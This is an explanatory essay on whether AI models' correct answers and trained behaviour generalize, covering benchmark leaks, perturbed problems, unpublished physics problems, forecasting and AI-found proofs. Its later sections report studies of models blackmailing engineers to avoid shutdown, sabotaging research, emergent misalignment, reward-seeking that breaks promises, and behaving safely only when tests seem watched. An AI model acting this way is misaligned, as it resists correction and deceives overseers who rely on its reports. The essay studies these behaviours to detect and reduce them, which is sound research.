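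A comparison with splicing can settle the question. Suppose a local equation fitted to the same training images gives trousers the right number of legs 60 percent of the time. If the model does so 62 percent of the time, there is little reason to credit it with a rule about legs. If it does so 99 percent of the time, local patches can't explain the difference, and the model has either copied whole outlines or learned a rule that covers the whole garment. Withholding some outlines from training would help separate those two possibilities.

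## Judging whether a correct answer shows a general ability

When a question has only one right answer, all correct responses give that answer, so a match with a training example is poor evidence of copying. We have to ask whether the model recalled the answer, adapted a close example, or worked it out.

Suppose a model is asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and answers 5,050. This sum appears in many books, so the model could have recalled it. It probably trained on far fewer texts that give the sum from 1 to 137, which is 9,453, but it only needs to put 137 into the formula n × (n + 1) ÷ 2. The formula does not directly fit 4 + 7 + 10 + ... + 139. A model that correctly answers 3,289 may have used the idea behind the formula, which is to pair the smallest number with the largest and work inward. Here that gives 23 pairs that each add up to 143.

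Researchers test models in much the same way, by changing the question until memory is no longer a good explanation for a correct answer. The table lists five kinds of test, starting with the one a model could most easily pass by recall.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for leaked questions | Recall of the questions, if the search was thorough | A leak that nobody found |
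| Rewording or renumbering questions | Recall of the exact answer | A memorized method for that type of question |
| Changing the rules of a task | Dependence on the usual version | Practice with the changed version |
| Unpublished questions | Recall of the answer | A close published example |
| Questions about the future | Any access to the answer | Simple forecasting habits, or other people's forecasts |

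### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

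One reason was that many of the tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16 percent of the full set. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

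Passing an unfair test can be evidence of a leak, much as reproducing a fictitious telephone listing is evidence of copying the directory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included a remark that this parameter may have been added in a later version of the software. The model evidently had information about later changes to the project, but that information could have come from the release notes rather than from training on the benchmark.

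OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the correct repairs and might have revealed them to the models, another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

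This is good evidence that tasks leaked, but it does not tell us how many points the leaks added to anyone's score.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning had found fewer leaks and no complete repairs. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, which has 113 problems that people wrote for the benchmark instead of taking them from solved code.

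### New words and new numbers

An easier precaution is to keep the problem and change its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Most models did worse than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o was among the models whose scores hardly changed.

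Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent on problems like this, and the researchers suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

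The evidence from changing the numbers is weaker than it first looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The paper measured the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms in each problem, so 44 and 58 score 3.4 while 440 and 580 score 5.4. Allowing for this difference explained half of the 8 significant changes.

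A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because with only 100 original problems, the score of a model that gets 80 right is uncertain by about 8 points either way. But a general claim that language models can't reason needs stronger evidence than such a drop. The result for problems with irrelevant clauses is unaffected, because the retest did not cover them. It seems to show a habit of using every number given, learned from school problems where nearly every number is needed. Someone can have that habit without having memorized any particular problem.

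Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests. The stronger of the four models tested handled paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting well. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they tended to calculate an answer even when a problem had an impossible premise. For example, if a problem said that a baker with 20 loaves sold 30, a model that reported the number left over would be applying a familiar method without checking that it fits. However, the strongest model tested was o4-mini, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and most of these problems are now too easy to tell those leading models apart.

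### Changing the rules

A model that has memorized a method can still solve a problem when only the numbers change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conditions of 11 familiar tasks but kept the kind of reasoning they require. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the digits stop at 8. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example 27 + 62. In base 9, 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the sum is 100, instead of 89 as in base 10.

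Another task was to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A model that has stored the mill tune as a list of notes can look up its fifth note, F. To name the fifth note when the tune is one tone higher, it has to transpose F to G.

GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual ones. Wu and colleagues included simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had interpreted the new rules correctly. They conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. That seems right, since people who have added in base 10 all their lives also make mistakes in base 9, so a lower score doesn't show that a general method is missing.

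*Executable Counterfactuals* objects that the model only has to follow a stated rule in these tasks. Harder questions require it to infer something hidden first. For example, given the total of a bill with an unknown discount, what would the total have been with one more item? On grade-school problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent when it only had to apply a change and 68.6 percent when it also had to infer a hidden fact. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent when the premises contradicted known facts.

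The performance of newer models depends heavily on the conditions of the test. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 programming problems to solve in languages that hardly anyone uses. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, look like the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the rare languages, even when it could see its errors and try again up to five times.

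Three months later, a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, tested models as agents that could write and run programs while they worked. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the earlier study, solved 319 of 320 problems across four of the languages. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and they did much worse when the researchers forbade this. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, averaged 11.3 percent with the same tools.

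The earlier study was therefore right that the models could not write these languages fluently, but they could still solve problems in them. Turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one is a useful general ability. When a model does this, though, we learn less from the test about what it can do without its familiar tools.

### Problems nobody has published

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The answers are numbers or expressions that nobody could easily guess. The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without:

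| Agent's model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

A score of 49 on one run of 50 problems is compatible with a true success rate from about 89 percent to nearly 100. The differences between the two columns are also small enough to be due to chance.

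Contributors wrote many of the problems by changing the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers. One problem is based on a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions but requires the result in four. Gemini and GLM used the formulas for five dimensions unchanged, as we'd expect from a model that retrieves a close example and fails to adapt it. Astra made the change correctly. Many of the problems depend on specialized formulas, so Astra's results without web search suggest that it had memorized much of the literature and could adapt what it had memorized.

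Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some problems leaked into the training data, because some contributors had used AI tools on them. But several of the model's answers that they first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the errors were in the experts' solutions. A model that had copied those solutions would probably have copied the errors too.

The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which use known techniques to extend a known result. Solving them is strong evidence that a model can adapt known techniques skillfully, but only limited evidence that it could devise a new one. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark from October, tests two of these abilities separately, with 63 problems that ask for a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions.

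### Answers that do not exist yet

A model cannot have trained on the result of an election that has not taken place. Forecasting questions therefore protect against recall better than any test with secret answers, as long as nobody knows the outcome when the model answers.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats this as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

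Metaculus usually compares two forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. On that scale, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the true outcome a probability about 22 percent higher on average, while a lead of 0.26 points means one about a quarter of 1 percent higher.

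The tie with professionals shows that the bots' methods work on new events, which is generalization in the sense used here. But those methods may be ordinary ones, such as checking how often similar events have happened before or averaging other people's forecasts found online. To find out how much the bots add beyond this, we would have to compare them with a simple program that only copies past frequencies and published forecasts.

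### Counting combinations of skills

Even when nobody can inspect the training data, we can sometimes show that the data are too small to contain everything a model can do. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) applies this idea to combinations of skills. The number of combinations grows so fast that a model that can handle most of them must be able to handle many it never trained on.

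Yu, Kaur and colleagues turned the argument into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). A model must write a short text on a randomly chosen topic, using several randomly chosen skills. For example, it might have to write a few sentences about beekeeping that contain a metaphor, a syllogism and a red herring. They found that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and took this as a sign that it was not just repeating combinations from its training data.

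For example, ten skills make 120 different sets of three, so with five topics there are 600 combinations. If the training data contain 150 texts, each using exactly three of the skills on one topic, they cover at most 150 combinations. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of all the combinations, or 480, must then have succeeded on at least 330 that were not in its training data. With 100 skills taken five at a time and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion combinations.

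The count is right only if each text covers one combination, but a text that uses ten skills contains 252 sets of five. In principle, 30 million such texts could cover all 7.5 billion combinations, though in practice the sets in different texts would overlap heavily.

Multiplying the frequencies of individual skills shows how rare their combination is only if the skills are independent. The same is true of the features two songs share. Suppose the training text has 1 million passages on the chosen topic, and each of five skills occurs in 1 passage out of 100. If the skills are independent, the expected number of passages on that topic with all five is 0.0001. But suppose half of each skill's uses are in satire, which makes up 1 percent of the passages. Each skill then occurs in half of all satirical passages, and about 310 of the 10,000 satirical passages on the topic should contain all five.

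Skills do cluster like this, so multiplying their frequencies can give an estimate that is off by a factor of millions. The argument still holds if the test draws its combinations at random, because clustering makes training texts repeat the same combinations and so cover fewer different ones. The argument fails when someone picks skills that naturally go together.

A new combination may also be easy. One hundred skills make only 4,950 pairs, and a large model has probably trained on all of them. The model might also put a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next without having learned any general rule for combining skills. The limit on length makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) provides better evidence. Small models trained on texts with two or three skills also got better at combining four or five. As in the experiments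 with withheld shapes and colors, the researchers controlled which combinations the models trained on.

### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Linear time means that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

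No model could have recalled either result, because neither existed beforehand. Someone who believes that models only recombine training examples can reply that the methods may still have come from the literature. Checking this means dividing each proof into its main steps and looking for each one in earlier work.

The natural comparisons for the spanning tree algorithm are the linear-time algorithm that Karger, Klein and Tarjan published in 1995, which relies on random choices, and Chazelle's algorithm from 2000, which does not but is very slightly slower than linear. If the new algorithm mainly uses a known technique to remove the random choices from the 1995 algorithm, it is an adaptation, though one that experts had missed for decades. If its central idea appears in neither algorithm nor anywhere else, the case for calling it a new method is much stronger.

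The comparison becomes meaningless if the steps are too small. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules. At the level of these steps, every proof recombines the same few rules, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Even when the pieces are described at a sensible level of detail, calling a proof a recombination doesn't explain how the model chose them. Suppose a proof needs 20 main steps, with 100 known techniques to choose from at each one. There are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. A model that finds a proof in days or weeks must be able to rule out nearly all of these sequences without trying them.

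Published work can make the choice much easier, though. If an earlier paper's outline determines 15 of the 20 steps, only 10 billion sequences remain, and a computer that can check each one quickly might find the proof by blind search. The most informative part of an AI proof is therefore the longest stretch in which no earlier argument suggests the next step.

The recombination claim is probably right only in that these proofs use many known techniques. If the model selected and adapted those techniques by rules it had learned from other proofs, it was doing rule-governed combination, which is Step 4 on the scale used for the tunes and counts as generalization. Specialists would have to judge whether either proof also contains an idea new to mathematics, which would be Step 5.

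Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This is good evidence that the ideas did not come from the three of them, but the ideas could still have been in an earlier paper. Alpöge, by contrast, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The spanning tree result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without help, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. Chandra and colleagues also mention cases in which the person prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise and so could hardly have supplied the method.

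A single proof shows that a system can solve a problem of that kind, but not how often it will. To estimate that, we would need to know how many comparable problems it had tried and failed to solve.

### Shalizi's mechanized tradition

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that language models synthesize as well as retrieve, but denies that this makes them thinkers. In a March talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argues that they generate text by formula, using the templates and conventions in their training data. Much of human culture is formulaic too, which Shalizi considers fine, and its formulas are traditions, so generative AI is mechanized tradition. "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself" is the key sentence in Ben Recht's account of the talk, *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026).

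Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) explains that training fits a model to the distribution of text in its training data, and that a prompt determines which part of that distribution the model samples from. The model can respond sensibly to a new prompt because it treats different-looking contexts as similar, which Shalizi calls smoothing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of hundreds or thousands of earlier letter writers. Shalizi concludes that these models give people access to what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect, the methods and knowledge a society has accumulated, as opposed to the intelligence of an individual, and that they are not reasoning or planning systems.

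Shalizi's view fits much of the evidence. The physics agents could reproduce specialized formulas without looking them up, and much of their success came from applying those formulas to slightly different problems. The view also doesn't count inherited material as a defect, since human physicists work from the same formulas.

The strongest reply is that we can't infer what a model learned to do just from how it was fitted. Nanda and colleagues' small network was also fitted to examples, yet it learned a method of clock addition that worked for sums it had never trained on. Calling its answers smoothed samples from a distribution would leave out the method that made them correct. A model that writes proofs may likewise have learned methods of reasoning because they helped it predict text.

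Developers also no longer train models only to reproduce existing text. They reward models for answers that pass a test, including proofs that a computer can check. Shalizi acknowledges in a note that developers can deliberately train a model toward a different distribution, and that the possibilities are huge. But this weakens the argument, because rewarding a model for finding correct proofs can lead it to produce proofs unlike those mathematicians usually write.

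Shalizi could still answer that the Riemann hypothesis followed from existing mathematics, and that Claude helped to draw out a consequence of that tradition. That description is reasonable, but it applies equally well to a human mathematician who proves a theorem. If drawing out such a consequence counts as synthesis, then saying that models only retrieve and synthesize sets no clear limit on what they can do. If it doesn't, the proofs are evidence against the account. Shalizi's view would be easier to test if he named problems that a system with all of a tradition's formulas, but no ability to reason, should be unable to solve.

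## Judging whether trained behaviour will carry over to new situations

Developers train models to behave well and usually check the result with invented scenarios, such as one in which an assistant finds that it could hide a mistake from its manager. A model that admits its mistake in every test like this may have learned to be honest about mistakes in general, or it may have learned only how to respond to scenarios like the ones it trained on. Its test scores may look the same in both cases, and the difference will appear only in a situation that nobody thought to write a scenario for.

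Bad behaviour raises the same doubt. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Science fiction often features computers that fight for survival, so the models may have been continuing a familiar plot. If so, knowing this would help predict when the behaviour will occur. The behaviour could still do harm, because a model with access to real email could act out the plot.

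### Withholding whole families of scenarios

Leaked questions can inflate a model's test score, and near-duplicates can do the same without any leak. Developers often generate thousands of scenarios from a few outlines. If they set aside a random fifth for testing, almost every test scenario will have siblings in the training set that differ only in names and details. A better procedure has four parts:

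1. Measure how far each test scenario is from the nearest training scenario, using features chosen in advance.
2. Group scenarios that share an outline into families, and keep whole families out of training.
3. Vary the surface of a scenario and its substance separately.
4. Plot good conduct against distance, next to the model's conduct before the training.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to report its own mistakes. The developer writes 1,000 scenarios in ten families of 100, such as bookkeeping, software and travel booking. Before training, the assistant reports its mistakes in 30 percent of the scenarios. The developer trains it on 800 scenarios picked at random and tests it on the other 200, where it reports its mistakes in 190, or 95 percent.

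The developer then trains ten new copies of the original assistant, each on nine families, and tests each copy on the family left out of its training. Together they report 650 mistakes in 1,000 scenarios, or 65 percent. Each copy trained on 900 scenarios, more than before, so a shortage of training data can't explain the drop.

The developer describes every scenario by five features: the kind of work, who would be harmed, whether anyone could discover the mistake, what the assistant would gain by staying silent, and whether it is chatting or using tools. A test scenario's distance from the training scenarios is the number of features on which it differs from the closest one.

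| Features that differ | Test scenarios | Mistakes reported | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random split) | 200 | 190 (95%) | 30% |
| 1 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 30% |
| 2 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 30% |
| 3 | 250 | 125 (50%) | 30% |
| 4 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 30% |

At a distance of four, the training made no difference. The 65 percent average depends on how many test scenarios are close to the training examples, so it doesn't predict behaviour in new situations. A curve that started at 80 percent and leveled off at 70 would be better evidence of a general disposition than this one, despite the lower score on familiar scenarios.

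The 65 percent is also less certain than 1,000 scenarios would suggest. If the ten family scores range from 17 to 98 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 points, the average is uncertain by about 21 points either way, compared with 3 points if the scenarios were independent. Reducing that uncertainty would require more families, because another thousand scenarios in the same ten would hardly help. Researchers can test simpler agents in a great many conditions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

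The developer could vary the surface of a bookkeeping scenario by replacing a law firm with a bakery. A change of substance would be to keep the law firm but put the wrong figure in the client's own records, so that the assistant has made no mistake. An honest assistant should still admit its mistake in the bakery version, but it should not take the blame for the client's error. If it apologizes in both cases, it has probably learned to apologize whenever a figure is wrong.

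Surface changes to a scenario can affect a model's behaviour more than a developer expects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

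### Stories as a source of bad behavior

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find the source of such behaviour. It traced a model's reply about being shut down to training texts on related themes. The study used influence functions, which estimate a training text's effect without retraining, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential texts tended to be related to the output more abstractly. Surprisingly, a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

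A thematic link rules out simple quotation, but little else. We would expect one whether the model was continuing a familiar plot or had learned a general attitude to shutdown from many such texts. The tracing is also uncertain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on language models in most settings, partly because a change in parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in behavior. The shutdown finding is therefore best treated as a clue to follow up with experiments.

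Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on blackmail. They considered three explanations: their training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, the behavior had carried over from training on other tasks, or the safety training had a gap and the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They mainly favor the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training used ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model works by itself with tools such as email. On this view, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do.

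To test this, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but misconduct in the tests fell significantly. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

This shows that stories can change how a model behaves in situations the stories don't describe. It is weaker evidence that older stories caused the blackmail, because good examples could counteract a bad habit wherever it came from. A more direct test would be to pretrain a model without fiction about rebellious machines and see whether it still resorts to blackmail.

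### Narrow training with wide effects

Training can also change behavior on subjects much further from the training data than the distance curve suggests. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained chatbots on answers containing code with security flaws. The chatbots then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

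In the control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. A common explanation is that a programmer who slips flaws into someone's code without telling them is a certain kind of character, and that the training made the chatbot more like that character in general.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behavior can spread in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Conversations covering fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains made up 5 percent of the training. The rest was standard. A comparison model had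 the same amount of training, all of it standard.

The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately designed tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. The researchers also withheld whole domains from the extra conversations. When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. When the conversations left out health and science, results improved across 10 health and mental-health tests.

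This is good evidence that the training taught something broader than how to answer health questions. But it may not work as well on every model. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

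A good score on one test of conduct also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on a large set of such tests and found that the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11. That was more than chance would produce, so the scores probably have some common cause, but most of what each test measures seems to be specific to that test.

People also find it hard to predict which traits will change together. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to forecast how training a model to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies would affect the others. The best entry's forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if blank answers counted as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was about 0.85. Developers are therefore guessing when they decide which scenarios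 are "far" from training, so they should plot the curve with several definitions of distance.

### Teaching reasons as well as examples

In the blackmail research, Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from good examples or from the reasons behind them. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged across three test scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

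| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

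In every training scenario, the AI resisted the temptation. Training on ten thousand examples of the right choice, in situations very similar to the tests, prevented only about a third of the misconduct. Examples that also explained the choice prevented most of it. The results were similar when each version used the same number of examples, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

However, the better examples showed better conduct as well as better reasons, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The researchers gave the AI that wrote these examples additional instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules. In a sample response, the AI plans to document the problem and object through proper channels, while the response written without these instructions mostly analyzes the situation.

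The result from the advice conversations is more impressive because they are much less like the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and the AI only talks about it. But their effect also depended on the last step in preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training.

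Training close to the tests lowered misconduct in the three scenarios but not in a broader automated audit, which is the kind of gap that a split by family is meant to reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone. A developer who looked only at that result would have thought the problem solved. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways.

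In a related method called model spec midtraining, Anthropic trains a model on documents about its intended principles, and the reasons for them, before training it on examples of good behavior. The argument for this order is that examples alone fit many different rules. An assistant that refuses to delete a file might be protecting the user's data or just avoiding the delete command. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that the method made models follow the intended values significantly better, even in situations that did not appear in training.

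### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

A model may behave differently again after reinforcement learning, so developers would like to know in advance which behaviors will grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for the push that each round of training gives to a behavior:

push = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behavior × their average advantage

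The advantage is how far an attempt's score is above or below the average for the same task, in standard deviations. A behavior that occurs in 40 percent of attempts with an advantage of 0.2 gets a push of 0.08 times the constant. One that occurs in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 2 gets only 0.02 times the constant, but its push increases as it becomes more common. Such a behavior is easy to miss early on. If it occurs in 1 attempt out of 1,000, a test with 200 attempts has an 82 percent chance of missing it.

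*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to show that a trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, and 50 are correct. Thirty of the correct attempts and 10 of the incorrect ones have a confident tone. If training doubles the weight of correct attempts, the share with a confident tone rises from 40 percent to 70 out of 150, or about 47 percent, even though tone did not affect the grading. In an artificial setup with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and less common when they correlated negatively.

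Selection of this kind can't spread a trait that never occurs, so a developer can learn a good deal by testing a model's behavior before reinforcement learning, if the test is large enough to find rare traits.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a general framework for measuring these pressures, intended to let researchers test claims that have so far rested mostly on qualitative arguments.

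One such claim is that more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to work out what the grader wants. If there are 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets 1 percent of the practice, while working out what the grader wants can help with all 100. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this claim: with enough variety, this strategy could become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

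This complicates the usual advice to make training more varied. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding unused tools and more varied instructions to safety training made behaviour in their tests improve faster. Both results can be right, because variety makes narrow responses less useful but doesn't determine whether a general concern for honesty or a general habit of pleasing the grader will replace them.

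Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell those two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

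| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Another comparison suggests that this was not just because it had absorbed the documents better than the early version did. In 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences had more influence as training went on, while documents in which other parties disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, had about the same effect throughout.

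The result doesn't seem to apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One guess, which would fit the toy model in *Physics of RL*, is that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to favor attention to the grader. The o3 results also don't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

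### Whether the source matters if the behavior is reliable

For some uses, nobody needs to know why a model behaves as intended, as long as it does. A bank that uses a model only to sort complaint letters can test it on last month's letters, and if next month's are similar, the reason for its accuracy hardly matters.

Calling a behavior reliable in new situations is a prediction, and tests can't support it without some idea of what the behavior depends on. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It would have passed any number of tests on similar levels. Someone who knew that it was running to the right rather than seeking the coin could have predicted that it would fail once the coin was somewhere else, even though there was no sign of this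 in its test results.

In the same way, a model can behave well for the wrong reason. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing a program that merely passes the tests, but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. An honest model would submit the same program and get the same reward, so further training of this kind would not correct the difference. But the two would probably behave differently on a task where cheating was impossible to detect. Ordinary scores can hide the problem as it grows. In the experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests, and in some cases their normal scores stayed the same or improved.

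The reply has a limit, because a behavior may no longer depend on what first produced it. A model might first learn honesty from stories in which liars get caught, and later be honest when nobody could catch it. Its training history can suggest what to test, but the test is still necessary. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 had learned about the grader and measured whether its conduct changed too, which they could do without knowing which examples had shaped the model. A developer who suspects that an assistant reports mistakes only when someone might discover them can do something similar by leaving all scenarios where discovery is impossible out of training, then testing the assistant on them.
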